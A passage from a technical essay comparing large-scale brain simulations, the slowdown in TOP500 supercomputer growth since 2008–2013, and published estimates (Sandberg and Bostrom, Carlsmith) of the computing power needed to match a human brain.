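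In 2013, Markus Diesmann of Germany's Jülich Research Centre, one of the K computer researchers, expected exaflop machines to make it possible to simulate a whole brain at the level of neurons and synapses. He hoped to have such machines within a decade. The LineShine run of 2026 largely matched his expectation on size, though its 100 trillion synapses are only a tenth of a whole brain's total if the K computer's network was 1% of a brain.

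### Simulations with tens of billions of neurons

RIKEN, the Japanese research institute that operated the K computer, claims that a program called MONET ran the first human-scale brain simulation. In 2022, MONET simulated 45 billion neurons and 35 trillion synapses on Fugaku and reproduced two rhythms of a resting brain. The model covered the cortex, thalamus and cerebellum but had only about half of the human brain's neurons.

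Digital Brain simulated the full 86 billion neurons of the human brain. Its real-time factor, the ratio of computing time to simulated time, was 65 when neurons fired about 7 times a second, 78.8 at 15 and 118.8 at 30. From the lowest rate to the highest, the number of spikes rose more than fourfold, but computing time less than doubled. Much of that time must therefore go to work that each step requires regardless of how many neurons fire.

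Its synapse count is less certain. Lu and colleagues give an average of 1,000 synapses per neuron outside the cerebellum and 100 inside it, which adds up to 23.9 trillion, half the paper's total of 47.8 trillion. They may have counted each connection twice because it acts on two types of receptor. With either total, the simulated neurons have far fewer synapses than real ones, which can have as many as 10,000. Lu and colleagues attribute this to limited memory access and communication speed. They also left out learning and the time spikes take to travel.

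The 14,012 GPUs had 16 gigabytes of memory each, or less than 5 bytes in total per reported synapse. Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) write in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* that Digital Brain does not store individual synapses. Their own program, NEST GPU, stores each one, which takes much more memory but matters to researchers who want synapses to change independently. The largest network they actually ran had 230 million neurons and 2.59 trillion synapses on 1,024 GPUs of Italy's Leonardo supercomputer.

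Golosio and colleagues project from memory measurements that JUPITER, Germany's exaflop computer, could hold a network of 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, on the scale of the human cortex. This network would have 39 times as many synapses as their largest run. To estimate memory use on bigger machines, they had a few processors build their share of a large network without the rest. This test shows whether the network would fit in memory, but it does not measure the real-time factor because no spikes travel through the network.

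NEST GPU also ran a model of 32 vision-related areas of a macaque monkey's cortex, with 4.1 million neurons and 24 billion synapses. On 32 GPUs, the simulation was about 15 times slower than real time. This model's wiring and activity are more lifelike than those of the random network used for the largest run, but it represents each area by a patch of only one square millimeter.

The LineShine model has the most synapses of any run with a human number of neurons. Its timing tests took about 49 minutes of computation, but *CerebroSim* does not state how long a period of brain activity they simulated, so readers cannot calculate a real-time factor from the paper.

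### A detailed mouse cortex

A 2025 simulation of a mouse cortex had about a ten-thousandth as many neurons as the LineShine model but modeled each one in far more detail. The University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025) describes the simulation as having nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses across 86 brain regions. The university built it on Fugaku with the Allen Institute, a Seattle research organization that supplied data on cell types and connections.

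Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute told GeekWire that each neuron was modeled as a tree of hundreds of compartments. According to the University of Electro-Communications' Japanese release, *世界で最も精緻な仮想脳シミュレーションの一つが脳研究のあり方を変えようとする* (2025), the model also tracks calcium inside the cells and has 15 types of ion channel. Simulating one second of activity took at most 32 seconds. Arkhipov said that simulations this detailed often run thousands of times slower than real time, even when they are much smaller.

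*CerebroSim* credits the Fugaku run with an estimated 7.31 petaflops on 145,728 nodes. If the 32 seconds apply to the same run, the cost per neuron was

7.31 × 10^15 × 32 / (9 × 10^6) = 2.6 × 10^10 operations per simulated second

That is 11 times what Blue Brain had planned for. Multiplying it by 86 billion neurons gives 2.2 × 10^21 FLOP/s for a human brain in real time. This is close to the K computer result only by coincidence, because it measures the arithmetic the program performed, while the K computer figure measures the capacity of a mostly idle machine. The new figure is probably too high for the whole brain, because about 70 billion of the neurons are outside the cortex, most of them in the cerebellum, where the typical neuron is tiny and has few branches. The cortex alone, with 16 billion neurons, would need 4 × 10^20 FLOP/s.

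Arkhipov thinks a simulation of a whole macaque brain, with 6 billion neurons, could fit on Fugaku at a similar level of detail. If computing time grows in proportion to the number of neurons, simulating one second of brain activity would take about six hours.

| Run | Machine | Neurons | Synapses | Level of detail | Real-time factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM cat-scale, 2009 | Dawn (Blue Gene/P) | 1.6 billion | 8.9 trillion | Point neurons, learning | 643 at one spike per second |
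| IBM Compass, 2012 | Sequoia (Blue Gene/Q) | 530 billion | 137 trillion | Neurons of a planned chip | 1,542 |
| K computer, 2013 | K computer | 1.73 billion | 10.4 trillion | Point neurons, random wiring | 2,400 |
| MONET, 2022 | Fugaku | 45 billion | 35 trillion | Spiking neurons in three brain regions | — |
| Digital Brain, 2022 | 14,012 GPUs | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | Point neurons, no learning or delays | 65 to 119 |
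| Mouse cortex, 2025 | Fugaku | 9 million | 26 billion | Hundreds of compartments per neuron | up to 32 |
| NEST GPU, 2025 | Leonardo | 230 million | 2.6 trillion | Point neurons, random wiring | — |
| *CerebroSim*, 2026 | LineShine | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Point neurons, no learning | — |

### Projects that promised a brain

In 2009 Markram told an audience in Oxford that a human brain could be built in ten years. In 2013 the European Commission chose his Human Brain Project for a ten-year program with a planned budget of about €1 billion. The project's most prominent goal was to simulate the whole human brain on a supercomputer.

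In 2014, hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter against the project's direction and management, and the project changed its leadership and narrowed its aims. It ended in 2023 after spending about €600 million. It produced brain atlases, simulation software and a shared research platform called EBRAINS, but no working simulation of a human brain. Lu and colleagues, who simulated 86 billion neurons in China while the project was still running, describe its aim as a digital infrastructure for neuroscience. The project achieved that, but it had promised more when it won its funding.

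Other engineers built special hardware to avoid the delays of ordinary supercomputers. SpiNNaker, at the University of Manchester in England, connects a million simple processor cores through a network designed for very small messages. Its designers aimed to simulate a billion neurons in real time, or about 1% of a human brain. All million cores were running in 2018. In the best-known result, a small part of the machine simulated about 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses of cortex in real time. This was an advance in speed, since supercomputers had struggled to run the same circuit that fast, but the network had less than a ten-thousandth of the neurons the designers aimed to simulate.

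In December 2023, Western Sydney University in Australia announced DeepSouth, a machine that would perform 228 trillion synaptic operations per second, a rate the university compared to that of a human brain. If a brain has 100 trillion synapses, that rate allows each one 2.3 signals per second. At the 7 spikes per second used for Digital Brain, the same synapses would need 700 trillion operations per second, about three times DeepSouth's capacity. The advertised speed is also the hardware's maximum, like a supercomputer's peak speed, and was not measured in a brain simulation.

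Lu and colleagues doubt that special-purpose machines can simulate a human brain yet, citing a lack of hardware and the brain's irregular long-distance connections. The largest simulations so far have all used general-purpose processors or GPUs.

### Matching the neuron count and reproducing the brain

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes a simulation, which only has to produce the same outputs as the original, from an emulation, which has to produce them through the same internal causes at a chosen level of detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary does not mention, it would probably invent one.

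The human-scale runs are not emulations, and there is little evidence that they produce a brain's outputs. Digital Brain has the most ambitious test. Its developers scanned one of the paper's authors and adjusted the model until its activity matched his brain scans, with a correlation of 0.93 at rest. They then had him rate pictures in the scanner, inferred the signal his visual cortex had received, and fed that signal into the model. The model's activity predicted his ratings with a correlation of 0.575.

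This result is weaker than it sounds, because the model's input came from scans of the same man doing the same task, not from the pictures. The input may therefore have included some information about his reactions. Outside the input region, the match with his brain also varied widely, from 0.79 in the cerebellum to 0.35 in the brainstem.

Lu and colleagues found that networks of different sizes produced very similar scan signals, so the test did not require 86 billion neurons. They used 200 million neurons with 100 synapses each in this comparison. A brain scan averages the activity of huge numbers of neurons, so it cannot show whether individual neurons behave correctly.

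The LineShine team compared healthy and epileptic versions of its model by plotting the spikes of 5,638 neurons. The healthy version fired more steadily, which is plausible, but the team did not have the model perform a task. The mouse cortex simulated on Fugaku was also in a resting state, according to the Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations*. Arkhipov told GeekWire that the simulation lacked learning, detailed sensory input, and neuromodulators, the chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons respond. He warned that running a brain model on a supercomputer does not make it complete or accurate.

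More computing power would help with some of these omissions, but fixing most of them requires data. The LineShine and Digital Brain teams used scans to estimate how strongly different parts of the brain connect, then assigned the connections between individual neurons at random because no one has mapped the real ones. Zanichelli and colleagues report better results for the fruit fly, whose brain has only about 140,000 neurons. Researchers have mapped its wiring completely, and models based on that map have correctly predicted which neurons take part in feeding and grooming. The largest piece of human brain mapped in comparable detail is about one cubic millimeter. It contains roughly 16,000 neurons, and researchers have fully checked the wiring of 104.

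## 2008 to 2022: slower growth and the delayed exaflop

In June 2022 Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, became the first machine on the TOP500 list to pass an exaflop on Linpack. That was 14 years after Roadrunner reached a petaflop. The previous thousandfold gain, from ASCI Red to Roadrunner, had taken 11 years.

The fastest machines kept getting faster at the old rate from 2008 to 2013. Six machines led the list between June 2008 and November 2012, none of them for more than three lists. The five that led from June 2013 to June 2024 stayed in first place for four to six lists each. Some leaders used accelerators, extra chips that do most of the arithmetic instead of the ordinary processors.

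| Machine | Country | First list at No. 1 | Linpack speed on that list (petaflops) | Lists at No. 1 | Accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roadrunner | US | June 2008 | 1.03 | 3 | PowerXCell |
| Jaguar | US | Nov. 2009 | 1.76 | 2 | None |
| Tianhe-1A | China | Nov. 2010 | 2.57 | 1 | Nvidia GPUs |
| K computer | Japan | June 2011 | 8.16 | 2 | None |
| Sequoia | US | June 2012 | 16.3 | 1 | None |
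| Titan | US | Nov. 2012 | 17.6 | 1 | Nvidia GPUs |
| Tianhe-2 | China | June 2013 | 33.9 | 6 | Intel Xeon Phi |
| Sunway TaihuLight | China | June 2016 | 93.0 | 4 | None |
| Summit | US | June 2018 | 122.3 | 4 | Nvidia GPUs |
| Fugaku | Japan | June 2020 | 415.5 | 4 | None |
| Frontier | US | June 2022 | 1,102 | 5 | AMD GPUs |

### How much growth slowed

The Linpack speed of the top-ranked supercomputer rose 567,000-fold from the CM-5 in June 1993 to Tianhe-2 in June 2013, doubling 19.1 times in 240 months, or once every 12.6 months. It rose 65-fold from Tianhe-2 to LineShine in June 2026, doubling 6.0 times in 156 months, or once every 25.9 months.

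These two figures overstate the change somewhat, because Tianhe-2 was unusually fast for its date. A line fitted to the leaders of the 41 lists up to June 2013 gives a doubling time of 12.9 months, and a line fitted to the leaders of the 27 lists from June 2013 to June 2026 gives 22.4 months. Tianhe-2 was more than 50% faster than the June 2013 value on either line.

*The TOP500 List and Progress in High-Performance Computing* (Strohmaier, Meuer and colleagues, 2015) fitted a line to the speeds of the fastest computer on each November list from 1993 to 2014 and found growth of 89% a year, or a doubling every 13 months. The same fit for winners of the Gordon Bell Prize, an annual award for fast scientific programs, gave 85% a year. On average, the winning programs ran at about half the leading computer's Linpack speed. The fast growth before 2013 therefore extended beyond the Linpack benchmark,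 at least to programs that experts had tuned for months.

Growth in the combined speed of all 500 machines slowed about as much as growth in the leader's speed. The total rose from 1.17 teraflops in June 1993 (from a chart by Strohmaier) to 223 petaflops in June 2013 (The Register's *Top500*, 2013), doubling every 13.7 months. By November 2020 it had reached 2,430 petaflops (TOP500, 2020), doubling every 25.8 months. A line fitted to nine published totals from the later period gives a doubling time of 25.1 months.

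### Why analysts give two dates

This section starts in 2008 because growth in the speed of the slowest machine on the list slowed that year. Strohmaier and colleagues find that the speed of the machine in 500th place grew by 91% a year until 2008 and by 55% a year afterward. Growth later slowed further, to about 43% a year between June 2014 and November 2020, when the speed needed to enter the list rose from 133.7 teraflops to 1.32 petaflops.

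The slowdown is dated to 2013 based on the combined speed of all the machines on the list and the speed of the fastest one. The combined speed grew by 81% in the year to June 2013, from 123 to 223 petaflops, and by 23% in the following year, to the 274 petaflops given in TOP500's *Highlights* (2014). *Green HPC* also dates the slowdown to 2013, based on the average speed of all the machines.

| Measure | Period | Doubling time from first and last values (months) | Doubling time from a fitted line (months) |
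|---|---|---|---|
| No. 1 | June 1993 to June 2013 | 12.6 | 12.9 |
| No. 1 | June 2008 to June 2013 | 11.9 | 11.0 |
| No. 1 | June 2013 to June 2026 | 25.9 | 22.4 |
| All 500 | June 1993 to June 2013 | 13.7 | — |
| All 500 | June 2013 to Nov. 2020 | 25.8 | 25.1 |
| No. 500 | 1993 to 2008 | — | 12.9 |
| No. 500 | 2008 to 2015 | — | 19.0 |
| No. 500 | June 2014 to Nov. 2020 | 23.3 | — |

Total performance can keep growing while growth at the bottom of the list slows, because a few very large machines supply much of the total. Tianhe-2 alone supplied 15% of it in June 2013. The list's compilers said in a statement quoted by The Register (2014) that very large machines installed up to June 2013 had made up for slower growth at the bottom.

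The Next Platform (2019) reports Erich Strohmaier's explanation of the five-year gap. Companies own most of the machines near the bottom of the list, and they bought less, or nothing, when new computers improved less than they were used to. Government laboratories have steady budgets, so they saved for an extra year or two and then bought a larger machine. By 2013 the laboratories could not delay purchases any further.

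### The end of Dennard scaling

Strohmaier traces the slowdown to the end of Dennard scaling, a rule about what happens when chipmakers shrink transistors, the switches that make up a chip. Suppose every dimension shrinks to 0.7 of its former size, so that twice as many transistors fit in the same area. Under the rule, the voltage also falls to 0.7 of its former value, and each transistor can switch 1.4 times as fast. The power each one uses depends on its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt), its voltage and its clock rate:

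capacitance × voltage² × clock rate = 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4 ≈ 0.5

A chip with twice as many transistors, each using half the power, uses the same total power as before. Each transistor also switches 1.4 times as fast, so the chip can do up to 2.8 times the work.

The rule failed between about 2005 and 2007. Transistors had become so small that current leaked through them even when they were off, and lowering the voltage further would have increased the leakage. If the voltage and clock rate stay the same, shrinking the transistors still doubles the number that fit on a chip, but each one uses 70% as much power as before. The chip then needs 1.4 times as much power to do twice the work.

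Chipmakers used the extra transistors to put more cores on each chip. The Next Platform points out that doubling the clock rate reliably doubles a program's speed, while doubling the cores gives a smaller speedup unless the program divides very well among them. Linpack divides well, so this shortfall matters less for the TOP500 than the extra electricity the added cores use.

Strohmaier and colleagues had given a different account in 2015. They looked only at new machines without vector processors or accelerators and separated the number of chips from the speed of each. Linpack speed per chip grew by a steady 45% a year, before and after 2008. The number of chips per machine grew by 29% a year until 2008 and by 7% afterward:

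up to 2008: 1.45 × 1.29 = 1.87

after 2008: 1.45 × 1.07 = 1.55

The products nearly match the growth factors for the machine in 500th place, 1.91 and 1.55. By this account, chips kept improving at the same rate, but buyers increased the number of chips more slowly. The two explanations are compatible if newer chips cost more to power, or if buyers spent less on the machine because they gained less from each new chip. The 2015 figures omit electricity and prices, so they cannot show how much each possibility contributed.

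### Electricity and budgets

*TOP500 Meanderings* (Feldman 2017) reports that the largest power draw on the TOP500 list rose from about 2 megawatts in 2007, for ASCI Purple, to 17.8 megawatts in 2017, for Tianhe-2. Tech Monitor gave 4.7 megawatts for ASCI Purple, which would make the increase fourfold instead of ninefold. Owners therefore gained two or three doublings in speed just by using more electricity.

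They could not repeat this easily. A computer center that has used all the power its building can supply must put up a new building or wait for more efficient hardware. Planners of the first exaflop machines set a limit of 20 to 30 megawatts. In 2023, Frontier ran at 1.194 exaflops on 22.7 megawatts, which made it 35 times as fast as Tianhe-2 on 1.3 times the power. Operations per joule had risen 28-fold in ten years, doubling every 25 months. With little extra power available, speed could grow only slightly faster than efficiency.

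In July 2015 Jack Dongarra told The Next Platform that the list was "depressed" because of cutbacks and austerity in Europe and the United States, not because computer centers were waiting for new designs. But the slowdown at the bottom of the list began in June 2008 and continued long after the recession ended, so a temporary shortage of money cannot be the whole cause.

Delayed purchases probably did contribute to the slowdown later. The Next Platform's *The Calm Before The Exascale Storm* reports that the top 24 machines on the November 2019 list were the same as six months before. It suggests that universities and companies were waiting for the first exaflop machines to show which of the new chips worked well.

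### Older machines and missing ones

Until 2012, about 190 of the 500 machines were new on each list, so a machine stayed on the list for 1.3 years. *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (Benhari, Denneulin and colleagues, 2025) counts only about 100 new machines a year since 2020, which implies a stay of five years.

Keeping machines longer lowers the combined speed of the 500 because more of them are old, but it slows growth only while their average age is rising. Once the average age levels off, the total grows as fast as new machines improve. Longer use therefore explains some of the slowdown in the total after 2013, but it cannot explain why new top-ranked machines improved more slowly.

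The absence of Chinese machines from the list affects the figures for the top-ranked system more. insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025) reports that China is known to have several exaflop-class systems but no longer takes part in the list. Jon Peddie Research's *China’s LineShine tops the TOP500 and it did it without GPUs* (2026) reports that the country submitted no Linpack result between 2019 and LineShine's debut. This gap in submissions began too late to cause the 2013 break, since Chinese machines led the list from June 2013 until Summit took over in June 2018.

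Missing machines may still have made the slowdown look worse than it was. The doubling time from Tianhe-2 to Frontier was 21.5 months. If a Chinese machine had reached an exaflop a year before Frontier, the doubling time would have been 19.7 months, still much longer than the 12.6 months before 2013.

Some Chinese entries also hid part of the slowdown by raising the list's total performance and the speed needed for 500th place. China had 227 machines on the November 2019 list, and The Next Platform complains that many were sections of internet companies' clusters on which the owners ran Linpack for publicity.

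American export restrictions delayed at least one large machine. They kept the owners of Tianhe-2 from using newer Intel accelerators, so its developers designed their own. The upgraded machine reached 61.4 petaflops, but by then TaihuLight was faster.

### How graphics processors helped

GPUs made up for part of the loss because they do more arithmetic per joule. An ordinary core uses much of its circuitry to predict which instruction comes next and to reorder the work so that a single task finishes quickly. A GPU uses more of its circuitry for arithmetic and runs thousands of simple tasks side by side at a lower clock rate. Each of Summit's 4,356 nodes combines two ordinary processors with six GPUs.

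*Green HPC* finds that machines with GPUs perform about ten times as many operations per joule as machines without them. On the November 2020 list, 37 of the 40 most efficient machines used accelerators. insideHPC's *June TOP500 List Shows it’s Lonely at the Top* (2014) reports that 53 machines had accelerators in November 2013. By November 2020, the number had risen to 149.

The gap is smaller among the leading machines. Fugaku has no GPUs, and Benhari and colleagues estimate that it uses 1.71 million megawatt-hours over seven years, an average of 28 megawatts. It delivers 442 petaflops, or 16 gigaflops per watt, compared with 53 for Frontier. At Fugaku's efficiency, Frontier would have needed about 75 megawatts. *Green HPC* mentions a 2011 projection that an exaflop machine would need accelerators and up to 100 megawatts, but GPUs improved faster than projected.

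Switching from ordinary processors to GPUs brings a large gain only once. After that, speed depends on how quickly GPUs improve, and they use the same kind of transistors as ordinary processors. GPUs are also harder to program, and data often has to move between the processor's memory and the GPU's. A June 2025 headline in The Next Platform's *Top500* says that "even accelerators" had not brought the list back up to the Moore's-law line.

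### When the exaflop was due

Extrapolating the growth up to 2013 put the first exaflop machine in 2018 or 2019. Tianhe-2 was 4.9 doublings short of an exaflop, so at 12.6 months per doubling, a machine would have reached that speed in July 2018. The line fitted to all the lists up to June 2013 reaches an exaflop a year later, because Tianhe-2 was above the line. By the old trend, Frontier was three to four years late.

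Louisiana Tech University published a similar extrapolation, which predicted an exaflop in 2020 and added that 1 to 10 exaflops should be enough to simulate a human brain in real time. Its text gives only nine doublings between 1993 and 2013, but there were 19. At that slower rate, the exaflop would have arrived in 2024. The page also cites a 2013 talk by Horst Simon, one of the list's compilers, entitled "Why we need Exascale and why we won't get there by 2020", which correctly predicted that no machine would reach an exaflop on Linpack by that year.

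A supercomputer did reach an exaflop by 2020, but at lower precision. Fugaku reached 1.4 exaflops in June 2020 on the benchmark now called HPL-MxP, and 2.0 exaflops that November. TOP500 called these the first benchmark results above an exaflop for any precision on any hardware.

By 2015 forecasts were more cautious. The Next Platform reported estimates of 2019 to 2022 for the first exaflop system, and Frontier reached an exaflop in 2022. Strohmaier and colleagues expected performance to grow about 100-fold over the next decade instead of the usual 1,000-fold. The Linpack speed of the top-ranked system grew even less, rising 51-fold from June 2015 to June 2025.

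The combined speed also fell short of forecasts. In June 2013, The Register expected it to reach an exaflop in about two years, but it had reached only 672 petaflops by November 2016.

### Végh's ceiling

János Végh, a Hungarian computer scientist, thought that machines of the existing kind would never reach an exaflop on Linpack. In *The performance wall of parallelized sequential computing* (2019), he calculated that their speeds would level off at around 0.35 exaflops.

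His argument starts from Amdahl's law. Suppose a share *s* of the work has to run on one core while all the others wait. Then *k* cores finish the job faster than one core by a factor of

speedup = 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*) / *k*)

As *k* grows, the speedup approaches 1/*s* and never exceeds it. If a millionth of the work has to run on one core, adding cores can never make the program more than a million times as fast. The machine's top speed is the speed of one core divided by *s*.

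Nobody can measure *s* directly on a supercomputer, so Végh inferred it from the share of peak that each machine reached on Linpack. For a machine with many cores, his method reduces to

ceiling = Linpack speed / (1 − Linpack speed / peak speed)

TaihuLight reached 93.0 petaflops on Linpack, 74% of its 125.4-petaflop peak. Its Linpack speed could never exceed 93.0 / 0.26, or about 360 petaflops, no matter how many more cores of the same kind its builders added.

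Végh did this for the ten fastest machines of November 2018. He assumed that a larger machine would have the same kind of cores and the same *s*. He considered this assumption generous, because handing out work to more cores takes more time and should raise *s*.

Fugaku passed 0.35 exaflops in June 2020, Frontier reached three times that figure, and LineShine reached six times. Végh's formula gives a ceiling of 4.1 exaflops for Frontier and 11 for LineShine. LineShine's ceiling is 31 times TaihuLight's because its cores are 17 times as fast and its *s* is a little over half as large. The formula gives the limit for a single design, so the ceiling rose as engineers changed the design.

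In an example from his own paper, he tested the method on Piz Daint, a Swiss supercomputer. It predicted short steps well, but when the owners added GPUs, the machine ran about three times as fast as he had calculated from its earlier design.

The formula also treats every shortfall from peak as time when only one core is working. LineShine ran 20% below its peak for four and a half hours, which by the formula means that one core worked for 53 minutes while nearly 14 million waited. More likely, much of the loss occurs inside each processor, for example when cores wait for their own memory. This kind of loss does not grow as processors are added. Larger machines also solve larger Linpack problems, which need more arithmetic for each number the processors exchange, and this lowers *s*.

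Végh's second estimate used the time signals take to cross a machine and the time its operating system needs to switch tasks. It put the limit below 10 exaflops for Linpack and below 0.01 exaflops for programs like HPCG, a benchmark that solves sparse systems of equations. No machine has reached 10 exaflops on Linpack. Fugaku exceeded the limit for HPCG in 2020, and its result had risen to 0.016 exaflops by November of that year.

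Végh was right that programs with more communication hit their limits much sooner. For brain simulation, he estimated a maximum speedup of only about 1,000 from a single set of measurements. The 2026 brain simulation on LineShine used 11.2 million cores at 1.1% of their peak, equivalent to about 123,000 cores at full speed. Some of that arithmetic went into regenerating synapses that did not fit in memory, so the useful speedup was smaller. It would be as low as Végh's figure only if more than 99% of the arithmetic were overhead.

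## 2008 to 2026: later estimates of the brain's computing power

Most estimates from the 1990s gave a single figure for the whole brain. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, gave a separate figure for each level of detail at which a computer might copy a brain, and the highest is 10^28 times the lowest. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, instead estimated how much computing power would be enough to perform the brain's tasks. His central figure, 10^15 FLOP/s, is about the speed Roadrunner reached in 2008.

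### Sandberg and Bostrom's levels of detail

Nobody knew how much of the biology an emulation must include, so Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the cost of several levels. For most of them the calculation has the form

FLOP/s = parts modeled × operations per part per time step × time steps per second

More detail means more parts, and usually shorter time steps as well.

| Level of detail | What the program tracks | FLOP/s | Earliest year for a supercomputer |
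|---|---|---|---|
| Population model | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 | — |
| Spiking neural network | When each neuron fires | 10^18 | 2019 |
| Electrophysiology | Voltages and ion currents within each neuron | 10^22 | 2033 |
| Metabolome | Concentrations of chemicals within each neuron | 10^25 | 2044 |
| Protein complexes | States of groups of proteins | 10^27 | — |
| Single molecules | Random behavior of each molecule | 10^43 | — |

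Zanichelli and colleagues put the top of the range at 10^30, presumably because they leave out the single-molecule level. They give the memory requirement as 5 × 10^15 to 1.12 × 10^28 bits. The lower figure is 625 terabytes, and LineShine has about 20 times that much memory.

The dates come from *Brain performance in FLOPS*, in which AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, summarizes published estimates. The dates imply that supercomputers double in speed about every 13 months, as they did until 2013. For $1 million commodity computers, Sandberg and Bostrom gave the dates 2042, 2068 and 2087, which imply a doubling time of about 23 months.

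At a 2007 workshop on brain emulation, whose participants included Ralph Merkle and Robin Hanson, an informal poll put the necessary level of detail between the spiking network and the metabolome. The participants were not a random sample of neuroscientists. A later model from the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford group where Sandberg and Bostrom worked, draws the required level at random from a distribution centered near detailed electrophysiology, with a spread of one level. The estimates one level below and one level above that center are 10^18 and 10^25, a difference of 23 doublings. Supercomputer performance would take 25 years to grow that much at its pace before 2013, and 43 years at its pace since.

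The figure for the spiking network, 10^18 operations a second, may also be too low by the table's own method. Carlsmith points out that 10^15 synapses, each needing 10 operations at 1,000 steps a second, would require 10^19. But this calculation assumes that the program updates every synapse at every step. If it did the 10 operations only when a spike arrived, and each synapse received one spike a second, it would need 10^16 operations a second.

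### Carlsmith's question and his four methods

Carlsmith, whose training is in philosophy, consulted more than 30 experts for his report. He tried to estimate how many FLOP/s would be enough for any task a human brain can do, given the right software, which might be very hard to create. The minimum could be lower. He compares his approach to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many are enough for such a bridge, though a better design might use fewer.

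| Method | Starting point | Result per second |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Signals between neurons | 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP |
| Functional | Programs that do the retina's work, scaled up | 10^12 to 10^20 operations |
| Limit | The brain's power and the minimum energy of computing | At most about 7 × 10^21 bit erasures |
| Communication | Signals crossing synapses, compared with supercomputers | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP |

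He gives the mechanistic method the most weight. Overall, he thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to perform the brain's tasks, and he sees a less than 10% chance that they require more than 10^21 FLOP/s. He warns that his choice of experts probably favored low figures.

### The mechanistic method, step by step

Many chemical processes occur inside a neuron, but they affect what the brain does only if they change the signals the neuron sends to other cells. A model that reproduces those signals can leave out the rest. Carlsmith therefore estimates the computing power needed for signaling between neurons, learning, and any other way that cells influence one another.

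The signaling budget starts with the number of spikes that arrive at synapses:

10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second = 10^13 to 10^15 spikes per second

Bostrom had assumed 100 signals a second on each connection, and Kurzweil 200. Carlsmith used a much lower rate, based mainly on evidence about the brain's energy use. In 2003, Lennie calculated that neurons in the cortex average 0.16 spikes a second, and that an average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. Electrodes often record higher rates, up to about 10 spikes a second, but they tend to miss quiet neurons, which by one estimate make up more than 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex.

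At its simplest, a spike adds the strength of the synapse to the receiving neuron's voltage, which takes one operation. Carlsmith's upper figure is 100 operations, which includes a published estimate of 40 for how a synapse's effect rises and fades over 20 milliseconds, plus a margin for anything else. The resulting estimate is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

These operations can be imprecise. Most of the measurements he cites suggest that a synapse's strength carries less than 7 bits of information, so he guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be enough. TOP500 counts 64-bit operations, which need far more hardware, so comparing his estimate with a Linpack score understates what the supercomputer can do.

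The program must also decide when each neuron fires. A brain has at least 1,000 times as many synapses as neurons, so this might look like a small extra. But a synapse needs attention only when a spike arrives, perhaps once a second, while many programs recompute each neuron's voltage 1,000 times a second or more. The cost depends on the neuron model:

| Neuron model | Operations per step | Time step | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
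|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of an artificial neural network | 1 | 10 ms | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich model (two equations, many firing patterns) | 13 | 1 ms | 10^15 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley model (ion currents, no branches) | 120 | 0.1 ms | 10^17 |
| Deep network that imitates a cortical neuron | 2 × 10^7 | 1 ms | 2 × 10^21 |
| Detailed model with branches | 10^10 (rough guess) | 1 ms | 10^24 |

Carlsmith thinks the Hodgkin-Huxley model is more detailed than the brain's tasks require. His impression is that a substantial share of computational neuroscientists with an opinion on this, perhaps a majority, would agree. He uses 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s here too.

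Learning changes the strengths of synapses. The simplest rules adjust a synapse according to activity on both sides of it and take 3 to 5 operations per update. Gradient descent, the method that trains artificial neural networks, roughly doubles the computation needed to run the network. More elaborate models give each synapse several variables that change at different speeds, which may multiply the computation by 2 to 30. Carlsmith allows up to 100 operations per spike for learning, so learning also takes at most 10^17 operations per second.

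He adds nothing to his estimate for other kinds of signaling, because most of them are slower, less precise or rarer than spikes. A nerve ending may need about 400 spikes to release one packet of a neuropeptide, a chemical that spreads to many cells at once. Glia, the brain's other main type of cell, are about as numerous as neurons, but by one estimate each uses only 3% as much energy as a neuron.

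Electrical synapses, which let current flow directly between two neurons, are the hardest to dismiss on these grounds, because a simulation might have to update them at every step. With one-millisecond steps, it would update each one 1,000 times as often as a chemical synapse that receives one spike a second, so electrical synapses would have to be about 1,000 times rarer to need no more computation in total. Carlsmith leaves them out mainly because the experts treat them as minor.

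Adding the budgets for synapses, firing and learning gives 3 × 10^13 to 3 × 10^17. Carlsmith considers the inputs too rough to justify the factor of three and reports 10^13 to 10^17. The top of the range matches Bostrom's rounded 1998 estimate, although Bostrom assumed a hundred times as many signals per synapse and a twentieth as many operations per signal.

### Reasons to move the range

The estimate is low because it assumes that a synapse needs no computation between spikes. One operation per synapse per millisecond would take 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s, before any allowance for complications. Software can skip these operations if a synapse does nothing between spikes, but some models of learning have variables that keep changing between spikes.

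A different argument suggests that counting parts gives too high a figure. Carlsmith applies the method to a computer chip, the Nvidia V100, as if nobody knew how it worked. The chip has about 2 × 10^10 transistors, each of which could switch about 10^9 times a second. Counting each switch as one operation gives an estimate of 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times the chip's real capacity of about 10^14 FLOP/s. Neurons may likewise be low-level parts of a simpler scheme. Recordings show that the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons can often be described with about ten variables.

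The comparison does not show how large the error is for a brain. Engineers know that a chip groups its transistors into circuits for arithmetic, but nobody has found the equivalent grouping in the cortex. Standard neuroscience methods might not find it. In 2017, Jonas and Kording tried these methods on a simulated 6502, a 1970s microprocessor, with access to every transistor. They found interesting patterns but could not work out how the chip processes information.

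### How complicated one neuron is

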